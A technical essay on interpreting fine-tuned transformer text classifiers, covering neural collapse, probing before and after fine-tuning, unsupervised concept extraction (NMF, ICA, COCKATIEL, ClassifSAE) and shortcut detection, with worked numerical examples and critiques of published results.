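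Hill and colleagues probably measured the hidden states of all tokens in a text, joined into one vector, rather than the CLS vector alone. They report vectors of 168,960 numbers for CivilComments and 98,304 for MultiNLI, which are exactly 220 × 768 and 128 × 768. The loss acts directly on only one token position, so the classification token could have collapsed while the other positions kept NC1 high.

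Studies of language models mostly measure something other than the vectors of whole texts. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, treated vocabulary words as the classes and examined how BERT represents 425 gender-related words before and after three methods for reducing bias. All three methods made the alignment between token vectors and word embeddings more uniform. Only one reduced within-class variation, from 0.967 to 0.786, and the other two increased it. Wu and Papyan also used vocabulary entries as classes, in models trained to predict the next token, and found less within-class variation with larger models and longer training. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) also found that NC1 fell during next-token training. These results don't show how the vectors of whole texts behave in a topic classifier.

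A brief search found no published value of NC1 for the CLS vectors of a fine-tuned text classifier. It would take little computation, since it requires only the activation matrix A and the labels, and both covariance matrices are just 768 × 768. NC1 should be calculated separately for articles from the fine-tuning set and for new articles, because Yang and colleagues cite one study that found collapse only in training data and another that also found it in test data.

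### How label clusters move

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) examines how the vectors are arranged without computing NC1. It groups them into clusters so that each cluster contains only one label and the convex hulls of different clusters (the smallest convex regions containing all their points) don't overlap. If there is one cluster per label, a linear classifier can separate all the labels. If there are more clusters than labels, at least one label has vectors in several separate regions.

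They fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on five tasks. Only TREC-50, which sorts sentences into 50 classes, used the [CLS] vector. The table gives the number of clusters in the last layer and the accuracy of a small neural network trained on the frozen vectors to predict the class:

| Model | Clusters before | Clusters after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny (2 layers) | 399 | 51 | 68.12 | 84.04 |
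| BERT-mini (4 layers) | 127 | 52 | 74.12 | 88.36 |
| BERT-small (4 layers, wider) | 113 | 51 | 81.32 | 89.60 |
| BERT-medium (8 layers) | 110 | 52 | 80.68 | 89.80 |
| BERT-base (12 layers) | 162 | 51 | 85.24 | 90.36 |

After fine-tuning, every model had close to one cluster per class. Points are easier to separate in more dimensions, so rows with different vector sizes are hard to compare. Within each row, the vector size is the same before and after fine-tuning, so those two counts can be compared. The cluster count doesn't measure how tight the clusters are. One cluster per class is a much weaker condition than collapse to a point, because a cluster can be large and have plenty of structure inside it.

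On the other four tasks, which label words or pairs of words, Zhou and Srikumar tracked the distances between label clusters while fine-tuning BERT-base. The distance from each label to its nearest neighbour increased overall, although it sometimes fell temporarily. The clusters moved in different directions and by different amounts, so fine-tuning didn't simply enlarge the whole space, but their relative positions stayed largely the same. Under full neural collapse, all the distances would become equal and the original arrangement of the labels would disappear.

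Fine-tuning also made the vectors of training data and test data less alike. Zhou and Srikumar computed the distances between labels separately for each set and correlated the two lists. For BERT-small on a task about the function of prepositions, the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and accuracy fell from 86.26% to 85.08%. This was the only case where fine-tuning lowered accuracy, but the correlation dropped in every comparison they report for that model. A probe trained on vectors of articles that the classifier saw during fine-tuning may therefore transfer poorly to new articles.

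### Word order and meaning before and after fine-tuning

Cluster counts describe the task label. To find out what happens to other properties, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) trained the same probes before and after fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a BERT variant that uses the same weights in every layer (*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*). These encoders date from 2018 and 2019, so the results are best read as a historical reference point.

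Two of the fine-tuning tasks gave the clearest contrast. CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and SST-2 whether a film review is positive or negative. Three properties came from the tests by Conneau and colleagues: whether two neighbouring words are swapped, whether two clauses are swapped, and whether a noun or verb has been replaced. Mosbach and colleagues trained logistic regression in every layer, once on the hidden state of the classification token and once on the average of all the hidden states. The table gives the mean change in accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points:

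| Model and property | CoLA, [CLS] | CoLA, average | SST-2, [CLS] | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, swapped words | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| BERT, swapped clauses | +1.90 | +0.29 | −1.15 | −0.85 |
| BERT, replaced word | +0.26 | −0.29 | −1.28 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, swapped words | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| RoBERTa, swapped clauses | +1.84 | +0.02 | −0.63 | −3.83 |
| RoBERTa, replaced word | +1.05 | −0.55 | −2.40 | −3.61 |
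| ALBERT, swapped words | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |
| ALBERT, swapped clauses | −1.53 | −1.19 | −2.87 | −1.53 |
| ALBERT, replaced word | −1.39 | −1.40 | −2.75 | −2.82 |

Swapped words became easier to detect in all three models after fine-tuning on grammar and harder after fine-tuning on sentiment. This fits the tasks, because swapping two words usually makes a sentence unacceptable, while a film review often shows its sentiment through individual words. In the lower half of BERT, the changes for [CLS] were only +0.07 and −1.02 points.

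The changes for the other two properties were mostly smaller, and some went in unexpected directions. For example, fine-tuning ALBERT on CoLA made replaced words harder to detect, even though some CoLA sentences also contain errors of meaning. The figures are averages over six layers, so the last layer's CLS vector may have changed more or less than the average.

The comparison between CoLA and SST-2 is also imperfect because the models received different amounts of training. CoLA has about 8,600 training sentences and SST-2 about 67,000. With three passes over CoLA, one over SST-2, and batches of 32, the grammar models received about 800 weight updates and the sentiment models roughly 2,100. Some of the greater loss of information after SST-2 may come from longer training rather than the task. But the number of updates can't easily explain why word order became more readable after training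 on one task and less after the other.

### Gains that come from moving information

The simplest explanation for the 4.73-point gain is that the word-order information was already in the token rows and fine-tuning moved more of it to the classification token, [CLS]. If BERT had learned something new about word order, the improvement should also appear in the average of the hidden states, but there the gain was only 1.45 points. Fine-tuning also rarely raised the [CLS] score above the score that the pre-trained model's average had already reached.

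Mosbach and colleagues looked for this movement in the attention weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA with the classifier reading either the first token or the average of all tokens. They then measured the entropy of the first token's attention, which is zero if the token attends to a single position and highest if it attends equally to all positions. For a text of 11 tokens, such as the oil sentence, the maximum is log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

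When the classifier read the first token, attention entropy increased strongly in the last three layers, so the token was drawing on more of the sentence. Entropy changed little when the classifier read the average, and it fell in the last layer. Two distributions can have the same entropy but favour different tokens, so Mosbach and colleagues also used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total of attention weight moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. This measure showed the same contrast, with the largest changes at the first token in layers 11 and 12.

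This supports the idea of relocation but doesn't prove it, because attention weights show only which positions a token draws information from, while the value matrices determine what information it draws. RoBERTa is also a favourable case, since its pre-training did not train the first token to summarize a text. Mosbach and colleagues give this as the reason for RoBERTa's weak scores on swapped clauses before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on RTE, another test of whether one text follows from another, raised the swapped-clause score by 3.27 points at the first token and lowered it by 0.48 points in the average.

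After fine-tuning on CoLA, the CLS vector contains more usable information about word order, and the head can now use that information, even if the network as a whole learned nothing new about word order.

### Losses that may only be losses of access

Negative changes are just as ambiguous, because all these probes were linear. Fine-tuning might have removed a property, made the relevant differences too small for the probe to find with its training data, or left the property in a form that only a non-linear probe can use. Mosbach and colleagues say their results can't distinguish removal from a loss of linear access.

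Information can also become harder to read linearly in models not fine-tuned for classification. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) probed 25 modern language models and found that word identity was prominent in the early layers and increasingly non-linear in deeper ones, while grammatical endings remained linearly readable throughout.

Mosbach and colleagues also used a measurement that doesn't depend on a new probe. They put the original word-prediction layer of pre-trained BERT or RoBERTa back on top of the fine-tuned encoder and measured the combined model's perplexity on hidden words in Wikipedia text. Perplexity is higher when a model gives the correct word a lower probability. Perplexity rose during fine-tuning, more for SST-2 than for CoLA.

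They then replaced the fine-tuned layers with the pre-trained ones, starting from the top, and found that the changes responsible for the increase were in the last layers. This confirms that fine-tuning altered the upper layers substantially. It doesn't show that information about words disappeared, because the old prediction layer was trained on vectors in their old form. Rotating all the vectors, for example, would destroy its predictions without removing any information.

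A stronger test of removal would train a non-linear probe on the fine-tuned vectors with plenty of data. If the probe recovers the score from before fine-tuning, the property is still there in another form. If several kinds of probe fail on v but succeed on the pre-trained vectors, removal is more likely, though a better probe could still recover the property. For a property that correlates with the task label, the test should also compare the probe with the label-based baseline from the previous section, since tighter classes make the label easier to decode.

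### Which layers change

Zhou and Srikumar summarize earlier work, including that of Merchant and colleagues (2020), as showing that fine-tuning changes higher layers more than lower ones and doesn't remove linguistic information. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the Merchant study examined only BERT and concentrated on probes for words, phrases and sentence structure. Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on grammatical dependencies improved a probe for phrase types, which they interpreted as a gain in linguistic knowledge.

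The two studies probed different vectors, which may partly explain why the claim that nothing is lost seems to conflict with the falls after SST-2. A network can keep the grammar of each word in that word's own row and still carry less of it to the classification token. But the average in the table above also fell after SST-2, so the difference in position can't explain everything. The choice of properties and fine-tuning tasks probably matters too.

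*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) studied BERT with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The features in layer 3 changed little across fine-tuning tasks. The paper found mostly task-specific features in layer 12 and concludes that this layer largely discards general linguistic ones. This claim is broader than the probing results support. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn features that account for much of the variation, so if fine-tuning pushes the classes apart, the autoencoder can miss weaker differences within a class that a probe could still detect. For the same reason, a search for concepts in such vectors can find little more than the classes themselves.

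The pattern also appears outside text. *Seeds Before Objectives* (2026) fine-tuned w2v-BERT 2.0, a speech encoder with 24 layers, to transcribe Garhwali, a language with little training data. Linear probes predicted the transcript from frozen layers, and fine-tuning lowered their word error rate by 9 percentage points at layer 4, 48 at layer 20 and 53 at layer 24. Before fine-tuning, layer 16 was the best and the last layer had an error rate of 99.5%. Afterwards, the last layer was the best, at 46.6%. The paper calls the analysis exploratory because it covers a single training run. It also probes only for the fine-tuning task itself, so it shows where task information accumulates but not what happens to other information.

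### Newer encoders and decoder classifiers

A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats the comparison by Mosbach and colleagues on newer encoders such as ModernBERT. None of the studies above probes decoder classifiers before and after fine-tuning. We therefore can't use the figures for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to predict how many points a current model would gain or lose.

The effects of fine-tuning probably differ between models. ModernBERT, like RoBERTa, had no sentence-level task in pre-training, so fine-tuning may have to move a lot of information into its classification token, and the gains from doing so could be large. A decoder is already trained to use the whole preceding text at the last token to predict the next word. That token's vector may therefore start with more of the relevant information, which leaves less to gain from moving information there and more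 to lose. Probing the same articles before and after fine-tuning, at both the pooled vector and the average, would test these guesses on any particular model.

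## Finding concepts in the vectors without labels

A probe can only test for a property that the researcher has thought of and labelled. If the AG News classifier treats the name of a news agency as a sign of World news, probes for tense or company mentions won't reveal it. Concept activation vectors, which the next section covers, also need examples chosen in advance. Factorising the activation matrix A needs no labels. An algorithm searches the stored vectors for a small number of recurring patterns, or concepts, and the researcher tries to name them afterwards, though some may be impossible to name.

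### Splitting the activation matrix in two

A factorisation approximates A, which has n rows and d columns, by the product of two smaller matrices:

A ≈ UW

W has r rows of d numbers, where r is the chosen number of concepts. Each row wₖ is one concept, a direction in the vector space. U has a row for each text and a column for each concept, and the entry Uᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in text i. The vector of text i is roughly the weighted sum Σₖ Uᵢₖwₖ. (U and W are unrelated to the vector u and the head's matrices W₁ and W₂.) With 1,000 articles and 50 concepts, U and W together contain 88,400 numbers, compared with 768,000 in A.

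A small squared error, ‖A − UW‖², is not enough to determine the concepts. For any invertible r × r matrix R, the product of UR and R⁻¹W equals UW, so infinitely many sets of concepts fit the vectors equally well. The methods differ in the extra constraints they use to choose among them:

| Method | Amounts in U | Concepts in W | Works on v? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Any sign, uncorrelated if A is centred | At right angles to each other | Yes |
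| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | Zero or positive | Zero or positive | No |
| Semi-NMF | Zero or positive | Any sign | Yes |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Any sign, as independent as possible | Any sign | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Mostly zero | Any sign, and possibly more concepts than dimensions | Yes |

For DistilBERT, NMF needs u, the vector after the head's ReLU, instead of v. SVD gives the lowest possible squared error for a given r. ICA searches for directions in which the data look least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent signals looks more like one than the signals themselves do.

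Take four articles with vectors of three numbers, and two concepts, w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1):

| Article | Vector | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | (2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

If articles 1 and 2 are about oil prices, article 3 is about a merger of two banks, and article 4 is about a merger of two oil companies, the natural names for the two concepts are "oil" and "mergers". Apart from changes of order and scale, this factorization is the only exact NMF of these vectors with two concepts, partly because some of the articles happen to contain only one concept. With real vectors, NMF often gives different answers from different starting values.

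SVD also reproduces the four vectors exactly, but with the directions (0.80, 0.17, 0.57) and (−0.50, 0.73, 0.48). Article 1 becomes 2.18 times the first direction minus 0.51 times the second, and its middle entry is zero only because 0.37 and −0.37 cancel. This cancellation makes the directions hard to name. But because the SVD directions fit just as well as "oil" and "mergers", a good fit is no evidence that the classifier itself uses those two concepts.

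### COCKATIEL's concepts and their importance

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) applies a three-step method based on non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to text classifiers. The method finds concepts, ranks them by their effect on the output and links them to words. The main tests used RoBERTa. NMF needs non-negative vectors, so the researchers added a ReLU after the first dense layer of RoBERTa's classification head, where DistilBERT already has one. Their results therefore describe a slightly altered classifier.

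The method starts with texts that the model assigns to one class and cuts them into excerpts. In the reported results, an excerpt is either a whole text or a sentence of at least six words. Jourdan and colleagues advise against excerpts of one or two words because they consider their meaning too unfocused. The extractor turns each excerpt into a row of A, and NMF gives U and W. They write the product as UWᵀ, with the concepts as columns of W. They found it useful to treat a concept as present when its amount is among the highest 10% for that concept.

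The next step measures importance. The method multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, its mask, then rebuilds the vectors and runs them through the head. If M holds the masks and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the output is Y = c((U ⊙ M)W). The total Sobol index of concept i is

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The index for Mᵢ is the variance of the output when Mᵢ varies and all the other masks stay fixed, averaged over the possible values of those other masks and divided by the total variance. A concept that the head ignores has an index of zero.

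Suppose there are three concepts, each mask is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the class score is

Y = 2M₁ + 4M₂M₃

Concept 1 adds two points by itself, while concepts 2 and 3 add four points only if both are present. The variance of Y is 4. One unit comes from each of the three masks separately, and the fourth comes from the interaction between M₂ and M₃. The total index includes every interaction that a concept takes part in:

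| Concept | Share of variance by itself | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The total indices add up to 1.25 because the interaction counts toward the index of both concepts involved. An exact calculation is impractical with 20 concepts, so Jourdan and colleagues estimate the indices from a sample of masks spread more evenly than independent random draws.

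The index is simpler if only a linear layer follows the cut, as it does for u in DistilBERT. Each concept then adds a fixed contribution to a text's class score, regardless of the other concepts, and its index is its squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squares. Contributions of +2, −2 and +1 give indices of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. A concept that lowers the class score by two points therefore gets the same index as one that raises it by two, so users have to check the sign of the contribution to find the direction of the effect.

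The last step, occlusion, links concepts to words. The method removes one word or clause from the input, runs the extractor again and, keeping W fixed, records how much the amount of each concept falls. The published formula fits one concept at a time, which can exaggerate the amounts of concepts that overlap. In the example with four articles, article 3 contains no "oil", but fitting w₁ alone gives the article an "oil" amount of 0.4 because the two concepts share the third number. Fitting all the concepts together would avoid this.

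### Tests on beer and film reviews

Jourdan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict whether the overall rating in a beer review was above 3 out of 5. In 994 further reviews, annotators had marked the passages about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. For each of these aspects, the researchers picked the concept that best located the marked passages, and compared it with the best competing system, ConRAT, a network built to select passages as reasons for its predictions. The table gives averages over the four aspects in percent:

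| Method | Concepts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT | 20 | 43.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 |
| COCKATIEL | 20 | 40.6 | 58.4 | 47.0 |
| ConRAT | 10 | 38.2 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| COCKATIEL | 10 | 39.5 | 58.4 | 45.5 |

ConRAT had higher average precision than COCKATIEL with 20 concepts, although the paper claims that COCKATIEL had better precision, recall and F1 than every other method. COCKATIEL's clear advantage is in recall. It also leaves the trained classifier unchanged, and RoBERTa predicted the rating with 95.2% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for ConRAT.

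The RoBERTa classifier was trained only on overall ratings, yet its vectors contain patterns resembling the four aspects. The scores are probably somewhat optimistic, because they come from the same annotated reviews that were used to help choose the concepts. The test also doesn't measure how much a concept affects the predicted rating, so a concept could score well by matching the passages about aroma even if it had no effect on the rating.

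A second test, on IMDb film reviews, did measure the effect on the output. When Jourdan and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their Sobol indices, the class score fell faster than with a random order and much faster than with the reverse order. They repeated this on ten sets of 10,000 reviews. The test confirms that the ranking works, but this is not surprising, because the indices already measure how the output changes when concepts are weakened.

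Three concepts dominated each class in the IMDb model. Jourdan and colleagues named the positive ones "the favorite movie", "technically good/interesting movie" and "good comedy or family movie". In an older recurrent network they found only one important concept per class, which they took as a sign of simpler reasoning. But the published examples use 5 concepts for that network and 20 for RoBERTa, so this setting may explain part of the difference. They acknowledge that different people would choose different names, and that they did not test whether the explanations help anyone predict the model's behaviour. Jourdan later used the same approach in TaCo, a method for removing concepts that reveal a sensitive attribute (*L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, 2024).

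### Fifty components from 1,000 news items

Poché's published AG News run applies ICA with 50 components to the CLS vectors from the fine-tuned DistilBERT model. The number of documents is given as 10,000 in the tutorial's text, but the code uses 1,000 to save time. A second ICA fit on the same vectors, with the same settings, gave the same components, with a stability score of 1.0. This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that another 1,000 articles would give the same concepts.

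To measure importance, Poché multiplies the amount of a concept in an article by the gradient of the class score with respect to that amount. This estimates the concept's contribution to the score. The code then removes the sign and averages over all the articles. Some of the highest-ranked components were:

| Class | Rank | Component | Importance | Top words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1 | 7 | 0.111 | phelps, 200-meter, batter, inning, homered |
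| Business | 1 | 13 | 0.084 | pharmacare, procurement, costly, sector, marketer |
| Business | 4 | 7 | 0.042 | phelps, 200-meter, batter, inning, homered |
| Sci/Tech | 1 | 7 | 0.057 | phelps, 200-meter, batter, inning, homered |
| Sci/Tech | 2 | 49 | 0.053 | heat, 100-meter, fastest, 200-meter, 200m |

Read literally, the most important concept for Sci/Tech is swimming and baseball. A more likely explanation is that this component lowers the Sci/Tech score of sports articles, and the average of absolute values can't show that. Suppose a sport component has a weight of 1 for Sports and −0.5 for Sci/Tech, and 250 of 1,000 articles are about sport:

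| Articles | Number | Amount of the component | Contribution to Sports | Contribution to Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About sport | 250 | 3 | +3 | −1.5 |
| Others | 750 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Mean of absolute values | | | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Plain mean | | | 0 | 0 |

The component gets an importance of 0.75 for Sci/Tech, although it lowers the Sci/Tech score of every sports article by 1.5 points. Keeping the sign isn't enough to fix this, because ICA normally centres each component, so positive and negative amounts cancel in the plain mean, as they do here. The researcher also needs to average separately over articles with a high amount of the component, or over each predicted class. The code does keep the sign when Poché explains a single article.

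### Naming a concept from single words

The software finds the top words in this run in a separate step. For each word that occurs at least twice in the 1,000 articles, it runs an input containing only that word through the extractor. The words with the highest amount of a concept become its description. Poché notes that this is the only way to get words from Interpreto's ranking method when the vectors come from [CLS], since each article has only one vector.

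Single-word inputs are a doubtful way to name a concept. AG News items average 38 words, so a one-word input is unlike the fine-tuning data. It also lacks the context that gives many words their meaning. "Heat" could refer to a race, a basketball team or the weather, and "falls" means something different after "oil" than after "Niagara". A concept that depends on a combination of words may have no single word that activates it. Some of the results look like failures of this kind. For example, the words for component 24 are "stryker", "nfl", "armadillo", "homer" and "autodesk".

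The sign of an ICA component is also arbitrary, because flipping the signs of a concept and all its amounts leaves UW unchanged, and the top words describe only one end of the scale. The articles with the highest and lowest amounts of a concept would be a better basis for its name. Occlusion can then identify the words that matter in those articles, since it removes one word and keeps the rest of the context.

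### What the ConSim score tests

ConSim evaluates an explanation by testing whether it helps a language model, GPT-4.1-nano in this run, predict which class the classifier chose for new examples. The language model makes predictions with information about the concepts and with a baseline prompt that leaves them out. If the explanation is useful, the score with concepts should be clearly higher.

Poché ran the test with ten random selections of articles and reports a score of 0.29 with the ICA concepts and 0.28 without them. The tutorial doesn't report how much the scores varied between runs, so a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance. Poché concludes that the concepts are not really interpretable. The code divides both totals by ten even if it skipped a run, which would lower both averages by the same proportion and slightly shrink the gap, but would not change which is higher.

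The reason for the low score is less clear, because ConSim tests the concepts, their names and their importance values together. In this run the names came from isolated words and the importance values had no sign, so a language model might have been told in effect that swimming indicates Sci/Tech. The ICA components could be reasonable and still get this score. Repeating the test with signed importance values and names based on whole articles would show how much of the failure comes from the components. The baseline also raises questions, because if the score is the share of correct guesses, 0.28 is barely better than guessing at random among four equally common classes.

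### Concepts that repeat the classes

Poché observes that concepts fitted to all classes at once tend to match the classes, especially just before the head. After fine-tuning, the differences between classes account for much of the variation in A, so a method that minimises squared error fits its first concepts to those differences.

In the previous section's example, the first number in the vectors late in training separates the classes and has a variance of about 4, while the second records mentions of companies and has a variance of 1. SVD favours large variation, so with a single concept it keeps the class almost exactly and drops the mentions. ICA doesn't favour large variation in the same way, but it is also likely to find a direction that separates Sports from everything else, because the values along that direction have two peaks, which is very unlike a bell curve.

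Fitting a separate set of concepts for each predicted class removes this source of variation. All the articles in one fit have the same predicted label, so the concepts have to describe differences among, say, Business articles. COCKATIEL does this, and Poché also tries it, using semi-NMF with 20 concepts per class. But each class then has its own W, so its concepts aren't directly comparable with those of other classes. A fit to Business articles alone also can't show what distinguishes Business from Sci/Tech.

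In Poché's run, the class-wise concepts are still hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-nano named each concept from 20 example articles. One Sci/Tech concept concerns species and conservation, which is specific enough to check. But many of the names, such as "Concise reporting style with specific names, events, and dates" for a World concept, would suit almost any news item. The classifier labeled an invented headline about bio-engineered running shoes as Sci/Tech, and the concept that contributed most was "Factual, technical, and headline-like language with specific details".

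One possible reason is the small sample, since 1,000 articles give only 250 per class on average. The small language model may also write vague summaries. A third possibility is that Semi-NMF puts part of the class mean into every concept, because all the vectors of a class lie in roughly the same direction. The articles with the highest amounts of a concept would then just be typical of the class. Subtracting the class mean before fitting would test this last explanation. Poché does not report a ConSim score for the class-wise concepts, so it is unclear whether they are more useful than the ICA ones.

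### Sparse autoencoders and ClassifSAE

A sparse autoencoder turns a vector v into a list of feature amounts s, most of them zero, and then rebuilds v from the list:

s = σ(W_enc v + b_enc)
v̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

The amounts s for one text correspond to a row of U, and the columns of W_dec correspond to the concepts in W. A common choice for σ is TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. The network then has to reconstruct v from a few features, which can differ between texts. Without this limit, a network with more features than dimensions could copy v without finding any structure.

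Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) adapted this design to classifiers in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. They trained their ClassifSAE on one vector per text. The vector comes from [CLS] in the last layer for encoders such as BERT, and from the token just before the label in the second-to-last layer for decoders. ClassifSAE has twice as many features as the vector has dimensions, and k is 10.

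ClassifSAE adds two terms to the training loss. The first trains a linear classifier to reproduce the model's predicted label from a small subset of the features, which pushes the information relevant to the decision into that subset. The second discourages any feature from being active in more than 10% of texts. In a batch of 500 texts, for example, only activity beyond a feature's 50 strongest cases adds to the loss. After training, only the features in the linear classifier's subset, at most 20, count as concepts. The method needs no human labels at this stage, but unlike NMF or ICA, it uses the model's predictions.

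Le Bail and colleagues compared ClassifSAE with four other methods, each limited to 20 concepts. Two were ICA and an ordinary TopK autoencoder. ConceptSHAP searches for concepts from which a small network can rebuild the vectors well enough to preserve the classifier's decisions. HI-Concept adds a reward for concepts whose removal changes the output. The results for BERT on AG News come directly from CLS vectors:

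| Method | Labels preserved (%) | Labels changed by removing a concept (%) | Similarity of texts | Texts in which a concept is active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.80 | 0.57 | 0.063 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 99.58 | 11.35 | 0.123 | 26.3 |
| HI-Concept | 99.72 | 53.03 | 0.111 | 33.5 |
| TopK autoencoder | 98.63 | 0.92 | 0.130 | 24.2 |
| ClassifSAE | 99.14 | 14.27 | 0.157 | 9.6 |

The first result column gives the share of texts that keep their predicted label when the rebuilt vector replaces the original. This share is high for every method, so it does little to distinguish them. The second column is an average over concepts, counting only texts in which the concept is active. ConceptSim is the mean cosine similarity between texts that share a concept, measured with a separate sentence encoder.

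ICA's 0.57% suggests that individual ICA components matter little to the final label, which is relevant to Poché's run. The comparison is not quite fair to ICA, though, because its components are never exactly zero. Its figure therefore covers all texts, while the other methods are judged only on texts where a concept is active. HI-Concept's lead is unsurprising, since its training rewards an approximation of the same measure.

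The full comparison covers seven models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, and four datasets: AG News, IMDb and two collections of tweets. Le Bail and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models. For the two largest, they learned only extra input vectors and left the weights unchanged. Averaged over the datasets, HI-Concept's concepts changed the most labels in every model except Llama, where they changed 7.3% of labels and ClassifSAE's changed 17.6%.

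ClassifSAE had the highest average similarity score in the same six models. The paper says it was better for every combination of model and task, but its tables show ConceptSHAP slightly ahead on Llama, at 0.390 against 0.373 on a standardised scale. The measure also favours concepts about topics. Texts that all quote an official, for example, could share a clear concept but have little else in common.

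ClassifSAE did find subtopics in AG News as well as the four classes. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter decoder, one concept covered technology companies and another covered cybersecurity and spam. ClassifSAE may have had the advantage of more data than Poché's run, since it trained on the full set of 120,000 articles.

Le Bail and colleagues examined an error that shows the practical value of an unsupervised search. A fine-tuned Pythia-1B model classified a report of Lithuania's Olympic basketball win over the United States as World. Two Sports concepts were active, but so was a World concept that responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues attribute the error to this World concept and suggest that the agency's name often occurs in World news. The ICA run on DistilBERT also hints at this link, since the top word of its fifth-ranked World component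 is "afp". Deleting the agency's name and rerunning the classifier would be a simple test of their explanation.

### Shortcuts in two security classifiers

A classifier that relies on an agency's name has learned a shortcut, a pattern that often gives the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Shortcuts are a particular problem in security, where an attacker can exploit them. In the master's thesis *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models*, Marmello (2025) searched for shortcuts in two RoBERTa-type classifiers. One identifies the programming language of a piece of code with over 99.9% accuracy. The other assigns web requests to types of attack and does poorly on new data.

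Marmello first used methods that score the words of a single input. The scores suggested that the code classifier relies on keywords. In a Python function, a variable named "end" pushed the prediction towards Ruby, where "end" is a keyword. In a web request, the word "filename" pushed the prediction towards "directory traversal", an attack that reads files outside the permitted folder, although the request was of another type. Removing the word changed the prediction. But when Marmello averaged the word scores over many inputs, most of the top words for the code classifier were incidental names from individual programs, which showed little about its general behaviour.

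To find more general patterns, Marmello trained sparse autoencoders with 768 to 24,576 features on the upper layers of both models. Unlike ClassifSAE, these autoencoders read the hidden state of every token, so their features describe tokens in context rather than the pooled vector. In the code classifier, some features responded to groups of related keywords, such as "public", "private" and "protected". In the attack classifier, tokens from SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a request, stood out from layer 8 onwards but not in layers 6 and 7.

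The attack classifier also seemed to have few patterns specific to one class. In an autoencoder trained on its eighth layer, the same feature had the highest average activation for six of the ten predicted classes. But cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page, had a clear feature of its own.

Marmello then deleted up to 50 of the tokens most closely linked to a feature and compared the effect with deleting random tokens. Deleting the linked tokens changed predictions more, so those tokens matter to the classifier. It is less clear that the named concepts matter. The feature chosen for "throw" and "raise", which signal errors in code, also responded to "end" and "def", and deleting its tokens strongly affected the predictions for Ruby. A feature chosen for the numbers "01" to "08" also responded to "boot", "echo" and "src", which are connected with code execution.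 In both cases the extra tokens could explain the effect. Deleting each group of tokens separately would show which group the classifier depends on.

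## Whether the classifier uses what a probe or a concept finds

A classifier uses a piece of information if removing or altering it changes the classifier's output. Probe accuracy doesn't test this, because a probe learns its own weights and may rely on parts of the vector that the head ignores. If the head is a single linear layer, its weights show exactly what it ignores. Otherwise researchers have to edit the vectors, run them through the head and see how the output changes.

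### Directions that a linear head ignores

With four classes and a linear head z = Wv + b, the vector v can change along at least 765 of 768 independent directions without changing the class probabilities. At least 764 of these directions also leave the class scores z unchanged. They span the null space of W, the set of changes δ for which Wδ = 0. Typically, one further direction adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the softmax output.

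Take a smaller head with two classes and vectors of three numbers:

z_A = v₁ + v₂ and z_B = −v₁ + v₂

The third number is 1 if a text mentions a company and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 2 for long texts and 0 for short ones.

| Text | Vector | Mentions a company | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 1) | Yes | 1 | −1 | 88% |
| 2 | (1, 2, −1) | No | 3 | 1 | 88% |
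| 3 | (−1, 2, 1) | Yes | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| 4 | (−1, 0, −1) | No | −1 | 1 | 12% |

A linear probe can identify company mentions perfectly from the third number, but changing that number affects neither score. Length is just as easy to decode, but it shifts both scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same.

For a linear head, a researcher can subtract the average of W's rows from each row and split v into two parts. The part in the space spanned by the new rows determines the probabilities, and the other part has no effect on them. If a property can be decoded only from the part with no effect, the head doesn't use it. If the property can also be decoded from the part that determines the probabilities, the output varies with it, but perhaps only because the property correlates with the class.

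### Heads with a tanh or ReLU layer

This calculation works for DistilBERT at u, the vector after the head's ReLU, but not at v. There, a small change δ changes the class scores by

W₂ D(v) W₁ δ,

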